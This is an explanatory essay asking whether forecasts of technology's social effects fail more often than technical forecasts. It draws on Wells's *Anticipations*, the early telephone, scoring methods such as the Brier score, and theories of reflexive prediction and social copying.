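# Why forecasts of technology's social consequences fail, and whether they fail more than technical forecasts

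## Technical forecasts, social forecasts and how each is scored

In 1968 the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl repeated a remark, which he credited only to "somebody", that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". The remark apparently came from Isaac Asimov, according to The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile*. This is plausible because Asimov wrote in 1953 that the automobile was easy to predict from 1880 but a traffic problem was "very hard" to predict (quoted in Garson O'Toole's 2025 *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*).

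Pohl's remark about fiction also fits forecasting in general. People who forecast a new technology make two kinds of claim. A technical forecast is a claim about whether a device or method will work, how well, at what cost and by when. A social forecast is a claim about what people, firms, governments or cultures will do because the technology exists. Many writers on the future hold that social forecasts fail more often. Tom Vanderbilt argues in Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* that we can foresee what we will be able to do more easily than what we will be like. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* similarly describes the technological future as "relatively easy to foresee", unlike human nature.

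A testable version of the claim is that social forecasts come true less often than technical forecasts about the same technologies, made at about the same time and over the same horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to). Those who believe in this gap disagree about its cause. Some think social effects are inherently harder to foresee, and others think people forecast them carelessly. A more sceptical view is that much of the gap comes from which forecasts people choose to make and how they judge them afterwards.

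### The five questions

"Technical" and "social" are coarse labels, so it helps to break a forecast into five questions: whether the technology can be built, how good and cheap it will get, who will adopt it, what they will use it for, and how institutions and norms will respond. The first two are technical, the last two are social, and adoption lies in between.

The motor car is a convenient example because a careful forecaster wrote down his expectations at the right moment. H. G. Wells (1902) devoted the opening chapter of *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, to land transport in the coming century.

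By 1900 there was little doubt that cars could be built. The United States had 8,000 registered cars that year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*. Wells thought most of the experimental motors of the time were clumsy, smelly and impossible, but he took it for granted that engineers would soon produce a light, quiet engine. The type of engine was still undecided. Wells regarded the petrol engine as experimental and expected some portable store of energy, chemical or electrical, to replace steam.

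Wells predicted the quality of cars well, expecting a private motor carriage to cover three hundred miles or more in a day. But a forecaster also needed to predict the price, because only the rich could buy such a car if it cost as much as a house. Wells compared the pleasures of the private car with those of first-class railway travel, which suggests that he had well-off travellers in mind.

An accurate forecast of car adoption had to anticipate growth from 8,000 cars to 458,500 by 1910, 8.2 million by 1920 and 23.1 million by 1929. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) repeats a story that in 1903 the president of the Michigan Savings Bank tried to talk Henry Ford's lawyer out of investing in the new motor company because the car was "only a novelty". The lawyer invested $5,000 and made $12.5 million. The anecdote is second-hand, but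 it shows an error purely about adoption, since the banker did not doubt that the car worked.

The banker's mistake was about adoption, which is something people do, so by the definitions above it is a social error. Yet forecasters often derive adoption from price and performance, much as they would derive a technical figure, and studies differ on how they classify it. If a study classes adoption as technical, the banker's mistake becomes a technical error, and the measured gap between the two kinds of forecast shrinks.

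Wells correctly predicted many uses of motor vehicles, including trucks carrying goods and parcels, motor omnibuses, and private touring in which people could dine where they liked and stop to pick flowers. But Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966, in an essay that O'Toole quotes, that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. The editor Gardner Dozois similarly wrote in 1972 that plenty of science fiction could predict the car, and some could predict the drive-in cinema, but hardly any could predict how the drive-in would change teenage sexual behaviour.

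Pohl's line about the traffic jam leaves out that cities already had traffic jams in 1900. Wells called the central streets of large towns "almost impassable", and the vehicles blocking them were horse-drawn. To predict the motor traffic jam, a forecaster had to see that the car would not cure congestion. A 1908 magazine article, reproduced in Human Transit's *the mobile battery problem solved, in 1908! (quote of the week)*, predicted that Thomas Edison's battery trucks would cut congestion to one eighth of its existing level, because each truck would pull twice the load, take up half the space and go twice as fast. This calculation assumes that the amount of traffic stays the same. Wells saw that every widened street would produce "new whirlpools of traffic", but he expected moving platforms above or below the street to take much of the load. According to a reader's summary in the forum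 thread *Asimov on science fiction the reaction not the action*, Asimov later imagined a story that someone could have written in 1880, called "Crunch!", whose hero spends the whole day looking for somewhere to park.

The hardest part to forecast was how institutions would respond. Governments reacted early, and New York began requiring owners to register their vehicles in April 1901 (Federal Highway Administration, *Our Nation's Highways 2026*, 2026), but the direction of the response was difficult to foresee. Wells expected omnibus companies to win the right to build private motor roads after a struggle with the railways, but the fight that mattered in American cities was with pedestrians. Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) gives the median state speed limit in cities in 1906 as ten miles an hour, and judges mostly held that pedestrians had a right to the whole street. Road deaths between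 1920 and 1929 probably came to well over 210,000. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favoured fitting cars with devices to cap their speed and 161 opposed it.

A forecaster who extrapolated from the law and public opinion of those years would have predicted tight restrictions on cars. Instead, motoring groups campaigned to change laws, social norms and engineering standards, partly by spreading the insult "jaywalker", and by 1930 they had largely won. Norton argues in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that this was not a natural result of technical progress. If he is right, nobody could have predicted the outcome from the technology alone, however well they understood it.

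### Four ways to fail

Forecasts go wrong in different ways. The Federal Highway Administration's *Don't Blame the Future*, a wry look back at old transport predictions, has an example of each. Much of its material dates from 1892, when the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe life 100 years later.

The plainest failure is an event that does not happen. One of the contributors of 1892 expected a railway from New York to Argentina.

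Other forecast events happen, but at the wrong time. In 1996 a General Motors manager said that by 2012 a driver would tell the car where to go and then leave the controls alone until it was time to park. Driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers in some American cities years after his date. Whether such a forecast counts as false or early depends on how much delay the judge allows.

An omission is a failure in which nobody forecast an important effect. The highway agency's writer complains that none of the experts of 1892 foresaw, "even remotely", the future of the automobile and the highway. But the same list includes a prediction that electric carriages would replace horses. One judge might call this an omission and another a partial success. Vanderbilt gives a clearer example, a 1960s film about the office of the future that got the machines about right but showed no women working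 there.

Finally, a forecast may be too vague to judge. In 1892, one contributor expected "some new genius who is yet unborn" to solve the transport problems of great cities. The contributor gave no date and didn't say what would count as a solution, so nothing can ever refute the forecast.

Pohl was complaining about what forecasters leave out. Such omissions make the gap hard to measure, because most scoring methods start from a list of forecasts that somebody made, and omissions aren't on that list.

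### Hit rate, Brier score, calibration and baseline

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that a judge rates as having come true, usually within a stated margin of time. It requires only a claim from the forecaster, so it suits scored collections of old forecasts, which seldom included probabilities. Its weakness is that it relies on the judge's discretion. A Scientific American writer who graded old predictions about city life gave a rating of "partly correct" to the prediction that pneumatic tubes or motor wagons would deliver hot and cold meals to people's homes. The hit rate for the whole list depends on whether partly correct predictions count as hits.

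When forecasters do give probabilities, a finer measure is available. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts. In its usual modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

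Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given to event i and oᵢ its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose that in 1900 Ada and Ben each give probabilities for the same three events. A forecast counts as a hit if its probability is on the correct side of 50%.

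| Event | Outcome | Ada | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million cars in the US by 1920 | Happened | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrians lose their free run of city streets by 1930 | Happened | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| A railway from New York to Argentina by 1992 | Did not happen | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **Hits** | | **2 of 3** | | **1 of 3** | |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.34** | | **0.24** |

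Ada has twice as many hits as Ben but a worse Brier score, because she was certain that a railway would be built and it wasn't. Ben was wrong twice, but only mildly. Three events are far too few to show which of them is the better forecaster, because one bad miss can decide the ranking.

Squaring the gap encourages forecasters to state what they believe. Suppose Ben privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. If he says 0.7, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 1.0, his expected score worsens to 0.30. If the gaps were not squared, he would expect 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1.0. Stephan Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the absolute version therefore favours extreme forecasts.

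Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In Kolassa's made-up example, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 75%, because 9 of the 12 events given that chance occurred, but not at 0%, because 2 of the 8 events called impossible also occurred. Calibration alone proves little, since anyone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

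For that reason a score needs a baseline, a simple rival forecast that a good forecaster ought to beat. Brier took ten real forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times, and compared them with a constant forecast of 30%. The forecaster scored 0.19 and the constant forecast 0.42. Nobody knows that 30% in advance, so in practice the baseline is the usual frequency of rain in past records. Brier supposed a figure of 20% for it, which would have scored 0.44. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs to 2, and the modern equivalents are half as large.)

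Outside weather forecasting, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and either can be far off when a technology is young. In 1900, a "no change" forecast would have predicted 8,000 American cars in 1910, too low by a factor of 57. Registrations had multiplied by 2.5 in the previous year, and extending that trend for ten years would have predicted 76 million cars, more than 160 times the true number.

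Baselines matter most when someone compares technical scores with social ones, because the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. Suppose half the events in the technical set happen, but only one in ten in the social set. A baseline forecast that always gives those frequencies as its probabilities scores 0.25 on the technical questions and 0.09 on the social ones. A forecaster who scores 0.18 on the technical set and 0.12 on the social set looks better at social forecasting, but has beaten the baseline only on the technical questions.

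## The view that social effects are harder to foresee by their nature

After collecting old technology predictions and reading histories of invention, Luke Muehlhauser (2014) concluded in *Futurism's Track Record* that educated opinion has almost always badly underestimated what would become technically feasible. In his view, futurists did far better on feasibility when they respected known physics, though their dates were often too early. But "like everyone else" they showed little ability to foresee a technology's long-term social consequences. They were no better at predicting which working inventions would make commercial sense or become popular.

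This praise covers only one of the five questions, whether a thing can be built. Technical forecasts also include dates, and Muehlhauser marks futurists down on those. He also counts their forecasts of popularity, which concern adoption, among the failures. The gap he describes is therefore between forecasts of feasibility and forecasts of nearly everything else.

Muehlhauser called these views impressions and scored no forecasts, unlike George Wise, who had graded a large set of American ones in 1976. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that most predictions in every technical field had turned out wrong, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*. Muehlhauser later looked into the matter for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to the blog Cold Takes, whose author had also searched widely, the two of them found little, and their main finding was that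 old forecasts are hard to judge.

Even if Muehlhauser is right about the record, it could have several causes. Anyone who thinks social effects are harder to foresee by nature needs a reason that applies even to careful forecasters. According to *Why prediction is pointless* (2016), the psychologist Philip Tetlock separates sceptics who blame the world for failed predictions from those who blame the human mind. The four arguments below are all of the first kind.

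### Long chains

The simplest argument is that a social effect depends on several earlier developments, and the chance of a correct forecast falls with each one that must be predicted. Pedestrians in American cities lost free use of the street only after engineers had built a car that worked, manufacturers had made it cheap, and millions of people had bought one and driven it through town at speed. To forecast that outcome in 1890, someone would have had to predict all of this and the politics as well.

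Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of answering each of the five questions correctly, provided the earlier answers were right. The chance of a fully correct forecast falls with each question it depends on:

| The forecast runs as far as | Calculation | Chance that every answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be built? | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| How good and cheap will it get? | 0.8² | 0.64 |
| Who will adopt it? | 0.8³ | 0.51 |
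| What will they use it for? | 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| How will institutions and norms respond? | 0.8⁵ | 0.33 |

This forecaster is equally good at every question but gets 64% of complete technical forecasts right and only 33% of forecasts about institutions. We can therefore expect a gap even if people are no harder to understand than engines.

The reader who cited Milo gave airships as an example of how social forecasts depend on technical details. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century, flew a prototype in the mid-nineteenth, and began mass production shortly before the First World War. In the meantime, many writers predicted how airships would be used and how they would change the world, and nearly all of them were wrong. The reader blamed technical details that were hard to predict, such as the strength of the airframe and wind drag, which made airships useless for capturing cities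 or sinking navies.

If 80% is the forecaster's chance of getting each question right taken alone, the chance of getting all five right could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the errors all fall on the same occasions and zero if they never overlap. The errors probably overlap to some extent, because someone who understands what a car will cost is better able to predict who will buy one.

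A more serious reply is that a broad effect can come about in several ways. Wells expected great cities to spread far into the countryside as travel became faster, and railways, motor buses or private cars could each have caused this. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, compared with 64% for the technical forecast.

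The routes are not fully independent, since a long depression would have slowed all three. The higher figure is also for a less specific forecast. Predicting that cities will spread commits a forecaster to much less than predicting that families will move to suburbs where nobody can shop without a car. So it is a little unfair to engineers to compare their precise technical forecasts with broad social ones.

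Technical forecasts can also depend on long chains of uncertain links. A General Motors manager's 1996 forecast that drivers would hand over the controls by 2012 required sensors, maps, computers and software all to become good enough in time. Chains also get shorter as events settle the early links. By 1929 millions of Americans owned cars, so forecasters no longer had to guess whether cars would work, what they would cost or who would buy them. Someone forecasting the car's effects on institutions that year had two uncertain links left, the same number as a technical forecaster in 1890.

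### Forecasts that change what people do

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that a public prediction about human affairs becomes part of the situation and affects what happens next. He thought this effect, called reflexivity, was peculiar to human affairs, and contrasted it with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

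In a 1936 article, Merton had examined the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, meaning effects that people did not foresee when they acted. He gave several causes. People know too little, or they make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Some want an immediate result so badly that they ignore everything else, and some have values that oblige them to act whatever follows. His last cause was prediction itself. Merton argued that Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers helped to spread the labour organisations that kept it from coming true.

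In his 1948 essay, Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example was an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 when a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton called the opposite a suicidal prophecy, one that changes people's behaviour so that the prophecy fails. The philosopher Karl Popper later called such effects the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

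Forecasts about technology can affect whether they come true. Shops may stock a device because of a forecast that every household will soon own one, and a parliament may ban a machine that is expected to put half a town out of work.

If people react to forecasts, it is not obvious that a published forecast can ever be right. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani described how a forecaster who adjusts a figure to allow for the public's reaction has to adjust it again when the public reacts to the new figure, and so on indefinitely.

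Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of commuters who will drive into the city on a new road. Drivers dislike jams, so the more traffic the paper forecasts, the more of them stay away. If the published share is p, the actual share is

actual share = 0.8 − 0.6p

When the paper prints 80%, only 32% drive. If it corrects itself and prints 32%, 61% drive. If it then prints 61%, 43% drive.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about markets, proved that a published forecast can still be correct even when people react to it. The forecaster has to find the figure that the reaction leaves unchanged. Here that means solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. If the paper prints 50%, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.3, which is also 50%.

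*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that such a figure always exists if two conditions hold. The quantities must have limits, as a share does at 0 and 1, and the reaction must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome. Simon and the two economists relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, but the reason is easy to picture for a single share. The actual share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. Because it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

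The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a correct public forecast is possible provided the series of corrected forecasts settles towards some value. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1965 that he had misunderstood it. In the road example the corrections do settle, at 50%. But if the actual share were 1 − p, where p is the published forecast, publishing 80% would lead to 20%, and then publishing 20% would lead to 80%, without end. A forecast of 50% would still come true, though the forecaster would have to work it out before publishing anything.

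The proof is less useful here, because the forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this means knowing every equation, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose half the commuters ignore the newspaper and 80% of these drive whatever it prints. The share who drive is then 0.8 − 0.3p. If the newspaper still prints 50%, 65% will drive, and the correct forecast is now about 62%. A newspaper that reports on the same road every morning could discover this, but nobody in 1900 could have discovered how the public would react to forecasts about motor cars, because there was no record of earlier reactions to study.

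Perdomo (2025) has since relaxed this condition, proving in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can learn accurate forecasts without knowing the reaction, by publishing forecasts, seeing what happens and correcting them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many trials. This method suits a hospital that forecasts heart disease for thousands of patients, or a school that forecasts which pupils will struggle, but a new technology comes to a society only once. A forecaster could perhaps treat its arrival in different cities as separate trials, but there would be dozens at most, and people in later cities would know what had happened in earlier ones.

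Perdomo's method also works with sudden jumps, which matter because many decisions have thresholds. School counsellors may help every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below some line, and a parliament either passes a law or does not. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any published forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast matches the chance that results, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure will be right on average.

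But this forecast is useless, because its Brier score is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. Someone who always forecast 0% would score 0.01, because that forecast would reduce the events' probability to 1%. In a reflexive setting, a forecaster can be well calibrated without telling people anything, or can score well by making events easier to predict.

Others have attacked the 1954 results more directly. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects to Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem altogether, arguing that he needed to prove something about society, not mathematics.

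Still, reflexivity does not always make forecasting harder. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (such as drivers avoiding jams), from "trackers", who do the same (such as depositors in a bank run). If a group includes enough hermits, people learn from their wrong expectations and behaviour settles down. A correct public forecast is then possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it, as long as a correct unpublished forecast is possible. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster, a published forecast can come true even when an unpublished one would have been wrong.

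Published polls sometimes influenced voters during the 2012 American presidential campaign. Even so, Northcott (2015) reports in *Opinion Polling and Election Predictions* that several forecasters who combined many polls named the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. On the morning of those forecasts, bookmakers gave his opponent, Mitt Romney, an 18% chance of winning. So reflexivity alone does not rule out accurate social forecasts.

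The polls, however, had an advantage that technology forecasters lack, because they asked voters about a choice they already understood, a few days before they made it. Northcott notes that polls taken six months before an election do much worse. In 1900, a pollster could hardly have asked young Americans how they would use cars for courtship.

Most forecasts about technology reach too few people to change much, and technical forecasts can also affect their own outcomes. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers planned their investments around the forecast, which helped it come true. Merton's contrast between human affairs and comets puts much of technology on the human side, because engineers can act on forecasts.

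### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods. He had worked out the main arguments by 1935, but he did not claim until the preface to the 1957 book that he had refuted the opposite view "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow.

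The argument depends mostly on the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge. Popper's reason was that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today.

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a story to argue that nobody can predict a radically new concept. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented.

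MacIntyre named three other sources of unpredictability in human affairs. People cannot predict their own actions when these depend on decisions they have not yet made, which makes the future uncertain for everyone those decisions affect. Social life also resembles a game in which players try to outguess each other and hide their intentions, often while playing several games at once. Finally, trivial accidents can have large effects, as in Pascal's remark that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed the face of the earth. MacIntyre did not think everything was unpredictable, since people keep to timetables, for example, and suicide rates change little from year to year.

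Popper and MacIntyre were writing about history and social science, but their argument about new concepts applies at least as strongly to technical forecasts. A forecast of whether engineers can build a machine depends directly on a guess about what scientists and engineers will learn. Forecasting the machine's social effects also requires that guess, but only as one of several steps. If the growth of knowledge were wholly unpredictable, forecasts of feasibility would be the first to fail, yet Muehlhauser thought futurists made those fairly well.

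The likely explanation is that most inventions do not need a radically new concept. It takes less knowledge to say that people will fly than to say how, and people had the idea of the airship long before one flew. Another of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like a search engine. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as another reader replied, there are so many science fiction stories that one will fit almost any later invention. The story still shows that somebody could have the concept decades before engineers built the machine.

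Technical forecasters also did badly when the concept they needed did not yet exist. Nobody in 1880 forecast X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 while experimenting with something else. A reader of Muehlhauser's post listed antibiotics, home computers and the web among futurism's great omissions. Antibiotics also involved the kind of accident MacIntyre describes, since Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after a mould contaminated one of his dishes.

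Social change can also involve new concepts. In 1900 nobody could have forecast the word "jaywalker", for the same reason that nobody in MacIntyre's story could forecast the wheel. But a forecaster without that word could still have said that pedestrians would lose their right to the street. Popper accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions, such as what will happen to a price if supply falls. His argument is most useful for explaining why forecasts leave things out, but it gives much less reason to expect that the social forecasts people do make will be false more often than their technical ones.

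### People who copy each other

Most people decide about a new technology partly by watching others. They buy a telephone when their friends can call them on it, and they tolerate habits that their neighbours tolerate. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how unpredictable a crowd can be when its members decide this way. His example was a riot, but his reasoning applies equally well to new habits.

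Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to answer their phones at dinner. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be doing it before that person will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are doing it. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would start and nobody would follow, even though a survey would have found nearly identical attitudes in the two groups.

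Copying can also decide which of two rival products wins. In a simple model, two equally good products start with one customer each, and every newcomer buys the same product as an existing customer picked at random. If the first newcomer chooses product A, the second will choose A with a probability of two thirds, and an early lead tends to last. After 1,000 newcomers, every possible split is equally likely, so there is about a one in five chance that one product has won more than 90% of the newcomers. If each newcomer had tossed a coin instead, each product's share would almost certainly be between 45% and 55%. Matthew Salganik and colleagues observed similar effects among real listeners in their Music Lab experiment.

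This argument is harder to answer than the others because better information about the product or its buyers would not improve the forecast. In the example, both products are equally good and every customer follows a known rule, yet nobody can predict which product will win.

The reply is that copying affects some questions more than others. In the example, it determines which product people buy but not how many people buy one. A forecaster who wants to know how much time people will spend listening to music may not care which songs they choose. The reply doesn't always hold, since in the case of the phones at dinner the total jumped from 1 to 100.

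Copying also affects technical forecasts. By the definitions used here, the kind of engine that cars will have is a technical question, and when Wells was writing, petrol, steam and electric cars were still competing. Each petrol car gave shopkeepers more reason to sell petrol and mechanics more reason to learn about petrol engines, which made the next buyer more likely to choose one. The economist Brian Arthur argued in 1989 that this kind of feedback can lock a market into either of two rival technologies, depending on small early events.

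The uncertainty is also greatest at the start. After a thousand customers, the split between the two products hardly moves, so a forecaster can predict that it will stay where it is. But by the time people can see a technology's effects clearly, they may find the technology very hard to change, a problem known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma.

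## The view that social forecasts fail because they are made badly: the telephone, the aeroplane and the internet

Some people have described the social effects of a new technology early and well, despite long chains, copying and the other obstacles. Those who blame bad method for the poor record of social forecasts think that these people reasoned in similar ways, which others could learn. The general record doesn't show whether this is right. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a guide by an Australian research firm, calls predictions of specific technologies poor and predictions of their implications even worse, but such an average could come from many careless forecasters and a few careful ones. It is more useful to look at who forecast what about a particular technology, how they reasoned, and what happened.

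### The telephone

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues collected forecasts of the telephone's effects made between 1876 and the Second World War. They compared these with what had happened by the 1970s and asked why some forecasters had done better than others. Their sample was not random, so the study cannot show how often forecasts came true, but it does show how people arrived at them.

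Alexander Graham Bell made one of the best early forecasts. In March 1878, two months after the first commercial telephone exchange opened in Connecticut, he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company. Most telephones then came in pairs joined by a single wire. Bell thought telephone wires could be laid out like the gas and water pipes in large cities, with mains under the streets and branches into each building. They would link homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. He expected wires to join the offices of different cities later. All this happened, though fewer than half of American homes had a telephone until after the Second World War.

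Theodore Vail, who managed Bell's company, was equally ambitious. In 1885 he and his colleagues founded the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) to build long-distance lines. In its founding document, the company promised to connect every city in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and to reach the rest of the known world by cable. New Yorkers could telephone San Francisco from 1915 and London, by radio, from 1927. The first telephone cable across the Atlantic opened in 1956.

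Other forecasts went badly wrong. Journalists and reformers, but not the telephone's developers or experts in policing, expected the telephone to defeat crime. They pictured householders and policemen using it, but not criminals, who later ran betting and prostitution by telephone. The British Post Office engineer William Preece said that Americans needed the telephone but the British had plenty of messenger boys, a remark that Caslon Analytics includes in a list of "clangers".

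Pool attributed the best forecasters' success to their combination of technical knowledge and market analysis. Bell and Vail understood what a network could do, and they also had to work out who would pay for it. Journalists did not need to ask what a line would cost or how people would manage without one. Historians and social scientists might have asked these questions, but they published very little of importance on the telephone's effects.

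Preece's forecast fits this explanation poorly. He knew the technology as well as almost anyone in Britain, and his remark about messenger boys was market analysis, since a cheap substitute reduces demand. His analysis held up for a while. On the eve of the First World War, Americans had roughly ten telephones for every hundred people and the British had fewer than two. But he did not account for wages rising and telephones getting cheaper.

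Bell and Vail also had the advantage of running the business they were forecasting. When Vail predicted long-distance lines, he could build them, so some of their success is closer to carrying out a plan than to foresight.

The Bell companies went on to make market analysis routine. In *The Future of the Telephone*, a chapter of his 1910 history of the industry, Herbert Casson reported that half the cable ducts in New York were empty, reserved for the eight million people the companies' planners expected the city to have in 1928. He hoped this "foresight department" would grow into the first corps of practical sociologists. Judging by the 1920 and 1930 censuses, New York had about 6.7 million people in 1928, so the planners' forecast was about a fifth too high. A forecast of no change since 1910 would have been further off, at 1.9 million too low. But a straight line through the 1900 and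 1910 censuses gives 7.2 million, which is closer than the planners' forecast.

Predicting the number of telephone customers was easier than predicting what they would talk about. Companies marketed the telephone for business, errands and emergencies, and for decades many managers regarded long chats as a misuse of the line. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, point out that this improper use became the industry's main source of revenue. They also claim that the telephone was not originally meant for people to talk to each other, but Bell's letter describes that use. Early forecasts mostly missed sociable talk, but there were exceptions. According to *The Building of the Business*, another chapter of Casson's history, the Boston Times joked that a fellow could now court his girl in China as well as in East Boston, and worried about the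 new power of mothers-in-law. Without any market analysis, the writer had noticed a use that the companies neglected for a generation.

Pool also found that the telephone often had opposite effects at once. It let firms move their offices from their factories to tall buildings downtown, because managers could give orders by telephone, and it let families and other firms move to the suburbs. Someone who forecast only one of these movements was right about it but missed the other.

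### Wells and the size of cities

H. G. Wells forecast only the outward movement, but his reasoning shows what a forecast can achieve by combining the technical and the social. In *Anticipations* he supposed that people will spend only a limited time each day travelling to and from work, so the speed of transport limits the size of a city. People can live up to about four miles from the centre if they walk, eight if they use horses, and thirty if they travel at thirty miles an hour. Because area grows with the square of the radius, a city that spreads from eight miles to thirty has about fourteen times as much land to build on. Wells thought Londoners of the year 2000 might choose a home almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

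Wells had to guess at future speeds for the technical part of this forecast. For the social part, he needed only to assume that people would keep a habit that had changed little while transport improved.

In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations*. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, he found about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Many of the successes are social. Wells expected English to become the leading world language (though he allowed that it might be French), marriage to decline, more couples to go without children, and machines to leave an uneducated underclass without work.

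If social effects were impossible to foresee, nobody could earn such a grade. But it is only one man's grade, with no baseline and no separate figure for the social forecasts. Some of the successes also depend on when the grader looked. A larger share of American adults were married in 1960 than in 1900, so a grader in 1960 would have marked the forecast of a decline in marriage wrong. Wells's forecast of 40 million people for New York was about twice its actual population in 2007.

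The Wilson Quarterly calls Wells clueless about religion and women. He expected a kind of Unitarian Protestantism to dominate, and it apparently never occurred to him that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men. His error about women runs through one of his best passages, on the telephone. He foresaw that the mistress of the house would use it to order from shops, book theatre seats and call the doctor, while a businessman could bargain and threaten from his own library instead of going to London. Shopping and working from home both arrived, but Wells had assumed that the household itself would stay the same.

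### Ogburn and the family aeroplane

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn tried to turn such reasoning into a discipline. In 1922 he introduced the idea of cultural lag. *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) summarises it as the claim that technology changes before, and faster than, the society that has to adapt to it, and that this mismatch causes social problems. Ogburn's main example was the industrial accident. Factory machines injured growing numbers of American workers from about 1870, but the states began to pass effective compensation laws only around 1910.

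Forecasters can use the idea of cultural lag to look for laws and habits that suit the old technology, but not to predict how long the lag will last or which side will adapt. In 1920, anyone applying the idea to cars in city streets could have foreseen a conflict. In theory, though, speed limits might have adapted the car to pedestrians as easily as jaywalking rules adapted pedestrians to the car.

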